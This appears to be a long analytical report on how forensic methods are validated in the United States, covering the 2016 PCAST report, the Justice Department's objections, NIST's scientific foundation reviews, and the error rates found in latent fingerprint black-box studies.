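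The committee had considered and rejected both the Department of Justice and NIST as a home for the institute, but the two agencies took on parts of its intended work. In 2013 they set up the National Commission on Forensic Science, in which scientists, judges, laboratory experts, prosecutors and defence lawyers advised the Attorney General. In 2014 NIST launched the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), whose members, many of them practising examiners, draft and review technical standards for each discipline. NIST also greatly expanded its own forensic research in response to the 2009 report.

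The commission lasted four years. Attorney General Jeff Sessions declined to renew its charter, which expired in April 2017, and chose to develop forensic policy inside the Department of Justice. Slate ran a headline calling this a "Rejection of Science".

The commission could only make recommendations, but the department sometimes acted on them. In 2016, for example, it told its laboratories to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty", as the commission had urged. When the commission closed, outside scientists and defence lawyers lost their formal role in advising the Attorney General on forensic policy. The closure also returned forensic policy to a law enforcement department, the arrangement the 2009 committee had most wanted to avoid.

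OSAC survived, but its standards are voluntary unless a laboratory or government adopts them, and it has far less power and research funding than the committee wanted for the institute. It is still working on some of the problems raised in 2009. In September 2025, OSAC (2025) approved a request for research on how well people understand fingerprint examiners' conclusions, and ranked the need as high.

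## The 2016 PCAST report and the reviews that followed

In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST whether scientists could do more to ensure that forensic evidence in court was valid, beyond the steps the government had taken since the National Academies report. PCAST found that nobody had clearly set out what evidence a forensic method needs to count as scientifically valid, or checked individual methods against such a standard. The National Academies committee had called for measurements of accuracy but decided not to evaluate every discipline in detail.

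PCAST reviewed seven feature-comparison methods. Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, led the working group. It compiled about 2,000 papers and consulted scientists at the FBI laboratory and NIST. Harry Edwards, who had co-chaired the National Academies committee, also co-chaired PCAST's panel of legal and statistical advisers. The report, published on 20 September 2016, covers only evidence in court, because police can usefully follow leads from methods not yet validated.

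### Two kinds of validity

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. In 2016, paragraph (c) required "reliable principles and methods", and paragraph (d) required that the expert "has reliably applied the principles and methods to the facts of the ...". PCAST defined a scientific counterpart to each requirement. It left decisions about admissibility to judges, but judges must decide whether a method is reliable in order to apply the rule, and PCAST thought scientists should explain what reliability requires.

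Foundational validity corresponds to paragraph (c). A method has it if empirical studies have shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatability means that an examiner who sees the same samples again gives the same answer, with a known probability. Reproducibility means that different examiners who see the same samples give the same answer, also with a known probability. Researchers must also measure accuracy, on both mated and nonmated pairs, because examiners could agree with themselves and one another and still be wrong.

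A method can be valid for one kind of sample and not for another. For example, testing a DNA interpretation method only on mixtures from three people does not validate it for mixtures from five.

Validity as applied, which corresponds to paragraph (d), requires that the examiner properly carried out a valid method in the case at hand. German investigators once searched for a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes in three countries, including six murder scenes. After spending $18 million and testing more than 3,000 women, they discovered that she worked in the Austrian factory that made the DNA collection swabs and had contaminated many of them. DNA analysis had correctly linked the samples to one woman, but she had never been at the crime scenes.

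To establish validity as applied, examiners must have shown in tests that they can use the method, and must open their notes and procedures to review. They must also tell the court the false positive rate and sensitivity from the validation studies, and show that those studies used samples like the one in the case. If the studies found a false positive rate of 1 in 50, the examiner may not imply that the rate is lower.

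Commercial proficiency tests were a poor way to show an examiner's ability. They typically contained one or two problems a year, and the president of the leading testing company had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community". The company scored answers against the consensus of the participants, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. (PCAST hoped that laboratories would move to test-blind proficiency testing, which the Houston crime laboratory had already begun.)

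### Six criteria for a validation study

PCAST listed six criteria for the studies that establish foundational validity. Each guards against a different way of getting the error rate wrong.

A study needs enough samples and enough examiners, and the samples must resemble those in real casework. Otherwise researchers may measure how well examiners do on easy material. The false positive rate for complete, cleanly scanned fingerprints cannot be used to estimate the rate for smudged fragments. For biological features, the samples must also come from the relevant populations, because a feature that is rare in one ethnic group may be common in another.

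Examiners and anyone they deal with during the study must not know the right answers. A colleague who knows the answers can reveal them through a remark or hesitation. The design of a test can also reveal answers. In a closed-set test, the true source is always among the options, so an examiner can choose the closest one. PCAST found signs that many older firearms studies had underestimated the false positive rate by a factor of at least 100.

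Researchers must settle the design and the analysis in advance. Otherwise, if they found after scoring the answers that five difficult pairs had produced most of the false positives, they could decide that those pairs were unfair and drop them, which could make almost any method look accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to specify the analysis of a clinical trial beforehand for the same reason.

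The people who conduct or oversee a study must have no stake in its outcome. A laboratory whose staff testify every week has reason to pick easy samples and interpret doubtful answers generously. PCAST again compared validation with drug trials, which the manufacturer pays for but independent physicians usually conduct.

The data, software and results must be open to other scientists so that they can catch mistakes and recalculate the error rate under different assumptions, for instance with inconclusive answers left out.

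Finally, several separate groups must reach similar conclusions, because nobody can tell from a single study whether its volunteers were unusually good or its samples unusually easy.

### Why experience is not enough

PCAST accepted that experience qualifies experts to answer some questions, such as whether a fellow surgeon acted properly in the operating theatre. But how often two different fingers, guns or shoes leave similar marks is a factual question that requires measurement.

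Examiners also learn little from casework, since they rarely find out whether a match was correct and may repeat the same mistake for 20 years. Jurors cannot correct for this. If police find half of a torn ransom note at a crime scene and the other half in the defendant's home, jurors know from everyday life that unrelated scraps are unlikely to fit together. They have no such sense of DNA. PCAST imagined an expert testifying that a particular stretch of a gene was exactly 174 units long in both samples, which sounds impressive even though more than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length.

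Certification, accreditation and codes of ethics do not show that a method works, because pseudosciences can have them too. Agreement among practitioners does not show it either. Bitemark examiners defended bitemark analysis, but practitioners of almost any method would defend their own, whether or not it worked.

Some of the professions' standards were circular. The firearms examiners' association required "sufficient agreement" for a match, which it defined as enough agreement to make another source a "practical impossibility". When PCAST asked about this, the FBI laboratory replied that practical impossibility was the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement. The leading textbook on shoeprints allowed an experienced examiner to identify a shoe from a single mark if the examiner believed the mark would not occur on another shoe.

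Other researchers had tried to prove that every object is unique, although the National Academies committee had already rejected that argument for fingerprints. In a 2012 study, a runner made prints with 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, which he had worn over eight years, by carefully pressing the polished soles onto paper on a hardwood floor. The researcher could tell the pairs apart, but the study did not measure how often an examiner would match a partial print in mud to the wrong shoe.

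PCAST went further and said that without an estimate of accuracy a declared match has "no probative value". That seems too strong, because a trained examiner's opinion could well be better than chance, and therefore some evidence, even if nobody has tested it. But a jury has no way of knowing whether that evidence is weak or nearly conclusive, and is likely to assume the latter.

### The verdicts

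| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Researchers have measured the reliability of each step and can calculate the chance of a coincidental match |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when analysts rely on judgement; some software valid within limits | Analysts' choices can greatly change the result; tests supported the software only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA |
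| Bitemarks | Far from valid | No proper black-box study, and very high false positive rates in the studies that exist |
| Latent fingerprints | Valid | Black-box studies had measured accuracy, although they found more false positives than many jurors would expect |
| Firearms | Not yet valid | Only one properly designed black-box study, which no scientific journal had published |
| Footwear, when linking a print to one particular shoe | Not valid | No proper black-box study |
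| Hair under the microscope | Not shown to be valid | The studies that the Justice Department cited did not establish accuracy |

The two DNA verdicts differ because mixtures are hard to interpret. A sample from one person gives a short list of fragment lengths, which an analyst can compare with a suspect's. A stain from several people combines their lists, and the analyst may not know how many people contributed or which fragments belong together. Because many profiles can fit the same mixture, the chance that an innocent person "cannot be excluded" as a contributor may be millions of times higher than the chance of a coincidental match with a single-person sample.

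PCAST was most pessimistic about bitemarks. Examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST advised the government not to spend much on improving bitemark analysis, but it wanted fingerprint and firearms comparison turned into objective methods using image-analysis software. It did not assess whether examiners can determine a shoe's make and size, which it considered a much easier problem.

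### The evidence on hair comparison

As PCAST was finishing its work, the Justice Department published draft guidelines for testimony about hair. In a supporting document, the department called microscopic hair comparison "a valid and reliable scientific methodology", but added that the method could not identify a person by itself. It relied on a handful of studies from the 1970s and 1980s and did not mention that later researchers had found serious flaws in the main ones.

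PCAST also cited a 2002 FBI study of hairs from the FBI's own cases, in which DNA testing contradicted 9 of 80 microscopic matches, or 11 percent. PCAST was right that this hardly supports calling the method reliable. With only 80 cases, the true share could reasonably be as high as 19 percent.

The FBI and the Justice Department had meanwhile begun reviewing what examiners told juries in more than 3,000 cases involving hair comparison. Initial results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the cases in which their testimony was used against a defendant at trial. This figure measures how often examiners overstated the evidence, so the hair in some of these cases may still have come from the defendant.

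Both problems could occur in the same case. At Santae Tribble's murder trial, an FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask "matched in all microscopic characteristics". Tribble spent over two decades in prison before DNA tests ruled him out as the source of all 13 hairs, including one from a dog.

PCAST concluded that a department that uses forensic evidence to prosecute people should not also judge whether the forensic methods are valid.

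### Is feature comparison a kind of measurement?

The Justice Department announced on the day of publication that it would not follow the recommendations. The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) appeared three days later. In November the National District Attorneys Association (2016) sent Obama a nine-page letter of objections. The department did not issue a detailed reply until 13 January 2021, in the last days of the Trump administration. By then several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say.

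The prosecutors and the department attacked PCAST's claim that feature comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The department relied on the international vocabulary of metrology that PCAST itself had cited. Under its definitions, a measurement yields a quantity, and measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", such as the colour of a paint sample. Fingerprint and firearms examiners look at patterns and report their conclusions in words. The department argued that because they are not measuring anything, PCAST had no basis for imposing the standards of measurement science on them. *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, a 2021 court filing by the New Jersey prosecutors Suarez and Elson, includes the full text of the department's statement in its appendix.

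The National District Attorneys Association suspected that PCAST had called feature comparison a measurement science as a legal manoeuvre. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court had equated reliability with scientific validity only for scientific evidence. Rule 702 also admits "technical" and "specialized" knowledge, and a later case, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), allows a judge to look for a reliable basis for such evidence in the knowledge and experience of the discipline. The prosecutors argued that PCAST had used the label to move feature comparison under the stricter test, and had then written that test itself. They added that critics who had long denied that these methods were science now insisted that they were.

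PCAST (2017) replied to its early critics in an addendum, four years before the department's full statement. The addendum rests on the more general principle that no one should accept an empirical claim as scientifically valid until it has been tested. It does not mention metrology.

This principle holds despite the objection, although the department may well be right about the vocabulary. An examiner who says "match" has made a claim that is either true or false, whether or not the examiner measured anything. A home pregnancy test, an example PCAST used in 2016, also gives its answer in words, and we can still count how often it is wrong.

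The department also undermined the prosecutors' legal argument. It stated that whether these methods are metrology "has no bearing on their admissibility", because judges must screen evidence whether it rests on scientific or technical knowledge. *Kumho Tire* gives judges some freedom in how they assess reliability, so a court could lawfully accept less evidence than PCAST wanted, though that evidence might not satisfy a scientist.

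The Innocence Project and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, both asked the department to withdraw the statement. The Innocence Project's letter (2021) accused the department of misstating basic scientific principles. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, filed the other request, *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

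### Are black-box studies the only route?

The department's second objection is more substantial. In its abstract, *United States Department of Justice Statement on the PCAST Report* argues that science has no single recognised way to validate a method. Different experiments test examiners under different conditions, so a judge should look at the whole body of research rather than discard every study that misses one of PCAST's criteria. An error rate also depends on the samples and volunteers in the study that produced it, so it cannot apply to every laboratory and case. Black-box studies usually leave out safeguards such as verification by a second examiner. On this view, the risk of error in the particular case is what matters to a defendant, and the best protection is to have another expert re-examine the evidence.

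Several forensic organisations had already gone further in 2016, telling PCAST that black-box tests were valuable but that a method's validity could be established without them. PCAST reviewed the 26 written responses and found that none of these organisations had identified another way to establish validity. The organisations pointed to examiners' experience, professional standards, and research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary. All of these may help examiners perform well, but examiners have to be tested to find out whether they do.

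OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee compared forensic science with medicine, where doctors often rely on judgement when there are no good trials. PCAST answered that doctors act with a patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas an examiner testifying for the prosecution does not act with the defendant's consent or for the defendant's benefit.

OSAC's materials subcommittee conceded that nobody knew the error rate of hair comparison but denied that this made the method any less scientific. PCAST considered the unknown error rate to be the problem. Anthropologists had spent a century documenting how hair varies between people, but nobody knew how often an examiner would wrongly associate two similar hairs from different people.

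Mark Perlin, the developer of the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, rejected testing most clearly. In a murder case in upstate New York, TrueAllele and a competing program, STRmix, had reached different conclusions about whether a DNA sample contained a contribution of about 1 percent from the defendant. The judge excluded the software evidence because of insufficient validation, and the defendant was later acquitted. PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that they had to test such software on different kinds of mixture. Perlin said this was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to implicate the wrong person.

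PCAST was right not to be persuaded. The mathematics may be sound, but the program also relies on assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, such as how often a fragment fails to show up, and these could be wrong. Prosecutors later made much the same point in the filing that reprints the department's statement, in which Suarez and Elson opposed a court order to disclose TrueAllele's source code. They argued that studies of its output were enough, because "science means testing".

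The department objected to PCAST's insistence on one kind of test, not to testing itself. The objection had merit, because a flawed study can still be informative if its flaws are understood. Stephen Bunch, a firearms researcher, told PCAST about a 2003 study in which he had tested eight FBI examiners. The examiners compared items in sets, so some answers could help them work out others. Bunch estimated how many comparisons were truly independent and calculated an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate that was roughly twice the bound from the one firearms study PCAST accepted.

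PCAST still wanted at least two properly designed studies, but conceded that judges would have to decide whether one such study, together with "ancillary evidence from imperfect studies", met the legal standard.

Combining studies does not correct a flaw they share, so pooling ten closed-set tests that each underestimate the false positive rate will produce another underestimate. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that false positive rates across all the relevant firearms studies were mostly around 1 percent or less, and called this a good measure of the potential rate of error. The department did not state in its abstract how it counted inconclusive answers. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the department's view that no single error rate applies to all examiners and cases.

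The complaint about verification is fair, since a second examiner may catch some errors that a black-box study counts, but studies need to measure how many. They also need to measure how many errors re-examination by another expert catches. In the Madrid case, the independent examiner picked by Mayfield's own lawyers confirmed the false match.

OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee also worried that funding black-box studies would take money from research into how examiners reach their answers and how to make the methods objective. PCAST agreed in part. It thought that once black-box studies had validated a method, as they had with fingerprints, more of them would be less useful than work on objective methods. It also thought that examiners in a discipline without validation could stop testifying about their subjective method and develop an objective one instead.

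### The studies that PCAST set aside

On the day of publication, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria, and that the omission discredited the report. PCAST asked the department and others to name the studies. Respondents cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. PCAST also searched Interpol's surveys of the forensic literature. In late December 2016, according to PCAST, the department said that it had no additional studies to offer.

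PCAST clearly had the stronger case on whether it had missed qualifying studies. None of the respondents produced a study establishing that bitemark analysis is valid. Lesley Hammer, a leading footwear researcher, confirmed that nobody had yet published a test of whether examiners could trace a print to the right shoe from accidental marks. She said that West Virginia University was carrying out the first.

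The National District Attorneys Association made a different complaint, that PCAST had dismissed years of firearms research because it did not fit an arbitrary design. The examiners' professional association had given PCAST a list of more than 40 peer-reviewed studies, involving close to a thousand examiners around the world. In some of them, examiners had to match bullets to barrels made one after another in a factory, which should be almost identical. This sounds like a severe test, and the prosecutors reported that examiners did very well. They also pointed out that no PCAST member was a firearms examiner or had tried the tests.

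PCAST was justified in giving closed-set results little weight as estimates of the false positive rate. Using barrels made in succession makes a test harder, but an examiner who knows that every bullet came from one of the barrels provided can match some bullets by elimination rather than skill. OSAC's firearms subcommittee replied that real examiners often begin by sorting a set of bullets from a crime scene. That is a reasonable defence of the tests as a measure of sorting, but examiners testify in court that a bullet came from a particular gun, and in real cases the gun that fired it may not be among those examined.

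The prosecutors also defended two methods that PCAST had rejected. One was the combined probability of inclusion, a statistical method for DNA mixtures. They blamed the method's failures in Texas on laboratories that had misapplied it, and cited a 2016 paper that gave detailed rules for its use. In its addendum, PCAST noted that the paper had come out just as PCAST finished its report. It agreed that such rules were necessary but took no position on whether they were sufficient.

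The other was bitemark analysis. The prosecutors wrote that in child abuse cases only a few people may have had access to the child, and that a dentist can therefore often exclude all but one. A short list of suspects makes the task easier only if the injury is a bite and the dentist can tell one person's bite from another's.

### Did PCAST follow its own rules?

PCAST had demanded that people without a stake in the outcome oversee validation studies. The National District Attorneys Association objected that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which had campaigned against these methods for years, and that the working group included no forensic scientists or metrologists. Lander's position was a conflict of interest, but this matters less for a review than for an experiment because readers can look up the same studies and judge for themselves. The prosecutors also complained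 that the report had no bibliography, but PCAST had cited its sources in footnotes and posted online a list of the papers it had compiled.

Their charge that PCAST applied its criteria selectively is harder to dismiss. PCAST declared fingerprint comparison valid on the basis of two black-box studies, one by the FBI and one by another crime laboratory, both of which had a stake in the result. With inconclusive answers excluded, the estimated false positive rates were 1 in 604 and 1 in 24, a 25-fold difference. The firearms study came from an independent laboratory, but PCAST did not find firearms comparison valid because there was only one such study.

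A laboratory with a stake in the results would normally want its examiners to look good, so its evidence that they make mistakes is fairly credible. PCAST also noted problems in individual studies that might explain the different rates. And two imperfect studies may be better than one good one. But these are judgements about the weight of evidence, and the department wanted the firearms research to be judged the same way. In the addendum, PCAST did not explain why it had been more flexible about fingerprints.

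### The NIST reviews

The prosecutors wanted a new office inside the Justice Department to direct forensic research, while PCAST wanted regular reviews by an agency with no stake in the results, and chose NIST. With advice from scientists outside forensic science, NIST would publish an annual report on which methods had foundational validity and what their error rates were. PCAST asked for $4 million to pay for the evaluations but did not want NIST to regulate laboratories.

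The National Commission on Forensic Science made a similar request the same month. On 12 September 2016, eight days before PCAST published its report, NIST announced that it would review DNA mixtures first, then bitemarks and firearms. Congress funded the reviews starting in fiscal year 2018.

*NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIST reviews forensic methods. Its reviewers ask what empirical data support a method, and judge each source by whether it is available to others, reliable, and used or scrutinised by other researchers. They look for known test materials and adequate sample sizes, much as PCAST did, but have no fixed checklist. They also consider proficiency tests and laboratories' internal validation data, and interview practitioners. This is closer to the Justice Department's idea of weighing the whole body of research, although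 NIST expects the data to be open for anyone to check.

NIST's reviews have not followed PCAST's proposal for annual verdicts. NIST began its DNA-mixture review in September 2017 and issued the report as a draft. It has also issued a report on bitemarks, which draws on published research and an October 2019 workshop with dentists, statisticians and lawyers. NIST has since added reviews of digital evidence, on which it has issued a report, and footwear. It describes the footwear review as an effort to find out what public data support examiners' methods.

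The firearms review is unfinished more than ten years after NIST announced it. Members of the team spoke about it at conferences in 2022 and 2025, but in late November 2026 NIST's *Firearm Examination* page still listed the draft as unreleased, with a 60-day public comment period to follow. Judges therefore do not have the review's findings when they decide what a firearms examiner may tell a jury.

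## Fingerprint black-box studies, 2011 to 2025

In 2016, PCAST judged fingerprint comparison valid because of two black-box studies, one by the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis and one by the Miami-Dade Police Department in Florida. The FBI and Noblis have since run another, using a much larger database. Examiners made far fewer false matches in the FBI's studies than in Miami-Dade's, but the size of the gap depends on which errors and answers one counts.

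### The first FBI study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested examiners on 744 pairs of prints, 520 mated and 224 nonmated, each with one latent and one known print. Fingerprint specialists picked the latent prints, which came from 21 people, to cover a wide range of quality. To make the nonmated pairs difficult, the researchers looked for known prints that resembled the latent ones by searching the FBI's database, which then held the prints of more than 58 million people. A similar search had produced Brandon Mayfield's name in the Madrid case.

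The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience, and 83 percent were certified. Most had volunteered, while others took part because their employers encouraged or required it. Each received about 100 pairs of prints and had several weeks to work through them on a computer, without being able to return to an earlier pair. Examiners saw the latent print first and judged whether it was good enough to identify someone, good enough only to exclude someone, or of no value. Unless they chose "no value", they then saw the known print and declared an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

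The examiners gave 17,121 answers, 23 percent of which were "no value". In 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs where they had judged the latent print good enough to identify someone, they wrongly declared a match six times. The false positive rate was 0.15 percent with inconclusive answers in the denominator, which the researchers rounded to 0.1. PCAST excluded inconclusive answers, which gives 6 errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604, with an upper confidence bound of 1 in 306.

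Wrong exclusions were about 50 times as common as false matches. Examiners excluded 450 of 5,969 mated pairs, a false negative rate of 7.5 percent with inconclusive answers included in the denominator. Although 85 percent of the examiners made at least one such error, 65 percent said they were not aware of having made any since their training. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners exclude more readily because an exclusion usually requires less information than a match, and because their profession considers a false match the worse mistake.

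False exclusions were also more concentrated on particular pairs than false matches were. For example, 15 of the 18 examiners who saw one badly distorted known print wrongly excluded it. Five examiners made the six false matches, which were on six different pairs, and a large majority of examiners correctly excluded five of those pairs. Most of the latent prints in the six pairs came from galvanised metal, where the chemical treatment could make ridges look light instead of dark.

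For the 2012 retest, Ulery and colleagues gave 72 of these examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged before, without telling them. Including some follow-up tests of other participants, they retested four of the false matches, and the examiners repeated none of them. But with only four trials, the upper confidence bound on the chance of repeating a false match is 53 percent. The examiners repeated 30 percent of their wrong exclusions, which means many of those errors were more than momentary lapses.

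### Forty-two errors or seven

In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) gave examiners a task closer to an ordinary case. Examiners compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people, rather than with a single known print. They could attribute the latent print to one of the three people or exclude them all.

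Three certified examiners scored 320 candidate latent prints on clarity and detail. The researchers selected 160 across the range of difficulty and drew 80 of these at random for the study. The 109 participants came from law enforcement agencies across the United States and had at least a year's experience.

The examiners made 42 false matches. The false positive rate was 3.0 percent with inconclusive answers in the denominator and 4.2 percent, or 42 in 995, without them. The researchers suspected that 35 of the errors were clerical, such as a correct conclusion entered on the wrong line of the answer sheet. Removing those 35 leaves 7 errors in 960 conclusive comparisons. This lowers the false positive rate from 1 in 24 to 1 in 137, and its upper bound from 1 in 18 to 1 in 73.

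PCAST refused to use the lower figure as the study's result because it considers it inappropriate to drop errors from a validation study after seeing the answers. The researchers had conceded that they could not be sure which errors were clerical. People looking for clerical errors also tend to check only the wrong answers, although a clerical error can turn a mistaken judgement into a correct answer. A clerical error in a real case could also send the wrong person to prison.

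The practice had a precedent in a 2006 study of training exercises, which Pacheco and colleagues review. Experienced participants made 61 mistakes in 5,861 identifications. The researchers classed 59 of the mistakes as clerical, which cut the error rate from about 1 percent to 0.034 percent.

One result from Miami-Dade suggests that some of the 42 errors were misjudgements rather than clerical errors. When the researchers later sent examiners some of their own false matches again, the examiners repeated about 31 percent of them. A person is unlikely to make the same clerical error twice on the same print. The errors that examiners did not repeat could have been either kind, so we can't tell from this result how many of the 35 were clerical.

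A study can reduce disputes over clerical errors by making those errors harder to commit. Draft instructions for the FBI's later study, the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, describe software that shows one pair of prints at a time, makes examiners re-enter the pair's number, and asks them to confirm their answers before submission. If an examiner still enters the wrong answer despite these checks, it is reasonable to count it as an error.

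### The second FBI study

By 2021, the FBI's database had grown from 58 million people to 128 million, and its search software had improved. The closest wrong candidates were therefore likely to look more like the latent print than before. The FBI and Noblis wanted to know whether this had made examiners less accurate.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a study open only to people who had recently done casework for American government agencies. The study is named after 2022, but its invitation, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (FBI Laboratory and Noblis, 2023), gave examiners until May 2023 to submit their answers.

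The 156 participants each received 20 mated and 80 nonmated pairs from a pool of 300, without learning the proportions. They gave 14,224 answers. On nonmated pairs, 0.2 percent of all answers were false matches, 69.8 percent were correct exclusions, 12.9 percent were inconclusive and 17.2 percent were "no value". On mated pairs, 62.6 percent were correct matches, 4.2 percent were wrong exclusions, 17.5 percent were inconclusive and 15.8 percent were "no value".

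One examiner made most of the false matches. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 answers on nonmated pairs, so a false-match rate of 0.2 percent means about 23 errors (18 to 28, allowing for rounding). That examiner must therefore have wrongly matched at least a tenth of the nonmated pairs he or she saw. The false-match rate for everyone else was at most about 0.1 percent.

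The average of 0.2 percent therefore describes neither this examiner nor the others well. Leaving the examiner out would be another removal after the fact, and it would mislead because examiners like this one may also do casework. If the volunteers were typical, finding one among 156 is compatible with up to 3 percent of examiners being this unreliable.

The first study could not have answered that question. Its participants saw an average of 33 nonmated pairs each, and an examiner who makes no false matches in 33 comparisons could still have a true rate of nearly 9 percent. Even with no false matches in 80 comparisons, the upper confidence bound is 3.7 percent. The usual confidence bounds also assume that errors are independent, which clustered errors are not.

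### Comparing the studies on the same denominator

The published figures of 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2 percent are not directly comparable because the first two leave out prints that examiners rejected as having no value, while the third includes them. The table gives rates recalculated without "no value" answers. The figures for the second FBI study are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

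| Rate | Ulery and colleagues | Pacheco and colleagues | Hicklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, with inconclusive answers in the denominator | 0.15% (6 of 4,083) | 3.0% (42 of about 1,400) | 0.24% (about 23 of 9,450) |
| False positives, conclusive answers only | 0.17% (6 of 3,628) | 4.2% (42 of 995) | 0.29% (about 23 of 7,980) |
| False negatives, with inconclusive answers in the denominator | 7.5% (450 of 5,969) | 7.5% | 5.0% (about 119 of 2,390) |

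The studies rank in the same order by false positive rate on both denominators. With the 35 suspected clerical errors removed, the Miami-Dade rate is still the highest, at 0.7 percent of conclusive answers. This does not prove that the Miami-Dade participants were worse examiners, because each of their answers covered thirty fingers and several palms, which gave them many more chances to find a misleading resemblance. Each nonmated pair in the FBI's studies had only one known print, although a database search had picked it for its similarity.

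The order does change if we ask how often examiners failed to clear someone who had not left the print. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, calculate error rates with every inconclusive answer counted as an error. The rate on nonmated pairs rises to 21 percent in the first FBI study, about 32 percent in the Miami-Dade study, and 16 percent in the second FBI study, which now has the lowest rate of the three. But examiners in the second FBI study also rejected more of the latent prints in nonmated pairs as having no value, about 17 percent against 10 percent in the first. If those answers also count as errors, the rates are 29 percent for the first FBI study and 30 percent for the second, and the order of the two reverses again.

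Scoring every inconclusive answer as an error is too harsh, since some prints are too poor to support a conclusion. Luby and Kadane call this method extreme and use it to show how much inconclusive answers matter.

The choice of denominator also exaggerates the fall in wrong exclusions. With "no value" answers included in both studies, the rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, or by about a fifth, whereas the headline figures fell from 7.5 to 4.2 percent, or by nearly half. The studies used different sets of pairs, so even the smaller fall may not mean that examiners improved.

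### How many declared matches are wrong?

Courts began citing the first FBI study almost as soon as it appeared. In a case about the bombing of a federal courthouse in San Diego, the judge quoted the study's false positive rate of 0.1 percent when admitting the fingerprint evidence. The National Institute of Justice mistook this figure for the share of declared matches that are wrong. That share also depends on how many of the compared pairs of prints come from the same finger.

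A declared match was nearly eight times as likely to be wrong in the second FBI study as in the first, although the false positive rate was not quite twice as high. In the first study, 59 percent of the comparisons used for the headline rates involved mated pairs. Examiners declared 3,669 matches, of which six were wrong, or about 1 in 600. In the second, only a fifth of the pairs were mated. Examiners made about 1,770 correct matches and 23 false ones, so about 1 in 80 declared matches was wrong.

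The mix of mated and nonmated pairs can be even more uneven in casework. Suppose that only 1 comparison in 100 involves a mated pair and that examiners perform as they did in the first FBI study, with a sensitivity of 61 percent and a false positive rate of 0.15 percent, both calculated with inconclusive answers in the denominator. In 10,000 comparisons, they would correctly match about 61 of the 100 mated pairs and wrongly match about 15 of the 9,900 nonmated pairs, so nearly one in five declared matches would be wrong.

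An examiner who works through a long list of database candidates may face similar odds. Ulery and colleagues plotted how the reliability of a match changes with the mix of mated and nonmated pairs.

### Can error rates be multiplied?

All the rates above are for a single examiner, but laboratories usually have a second examiner verify a match. The Justice Department has argued that one can therefore multiply the two examiners' error rates. If each examiner wrongly matches 1 nonmated pair in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly match 1 pair in a million.

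PCAST replied that the errors may be correlated. Two examiners looking at the same pair see the same distortion and the same misleading resemblance, so a pair that fools one of them is more likely to fool the other. In the Madrid case, three FBI examiners and an independent expert all made the same false match. If each had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, this would have been a one-in-a-trillion event. (Knowledge of their colleagues' conclusions may also have swayed the last three.)

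The black-box studies let us check the assumption that examiners' errors are independent, because many examiners judged each pair without consulting one another. The assumption fails for wrong exclusions. In the first FBI study, examiners excluded 5.3 percent of the mated pairs they saw, counting inconclusive and "no value" answers in the denominator. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same mated pair 0.3 percent of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85 percent, three times as high. At that rate, a second examiner would have repeated about 16 percent of the first one's wrong exclusions. In the second FBI study, Hicklin and colleagues found that other examiners reproduced 15 percent of wrong exclusions.

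Together with the retest, these figures suggest that wrong exclusions depend on both the pair of prints and the examiner. An examiner picked at random wrongly excludes about 5 percent of mated pairs. The chance rises to about 15 percent if a different examiner has already wrongly excluded the pair, and to about 30 percent if the same examiner has. A second examiner would still catch about five in six wrong exclusions, but many laboratories do not routinely verify exclusions.

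False matches look more independent. No two examiners made the same one in either FBI study. In Miami-Dade, the researchers sent 17 of the 42 false matches to 14 other examiners for verification, and none of the examiners agreed with the original conclusion. With those 17 checks alone, the upper confidence bound on the share of false matches that a verifier would confirm is 16 percent, but the FBI studies provide many more comparisons. In the second FBI study, about 75 examiners saw each nonmated pair, so dozens of others could have repeated each false match. A verifier who works independently would probably catch the great majority of false matches like these.

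This is still not enough to justify multiplying the rates, because a few very deceptive pairs could produce most of the shared errors. Suppose one nonmated pair in 1,000 is so deceptive that half of all examiners would declare a match. Two independent examiners would then both be wrong on a quarter of such pairs, or 1 nonmated pair in 4,000 overall, which is 250 times the Justice Department's figure. The FBI's two studies used about 375 nonmated pairs between them, so they would have had about a 69 percent chance (0.999^375) of including no such deceptive pair.

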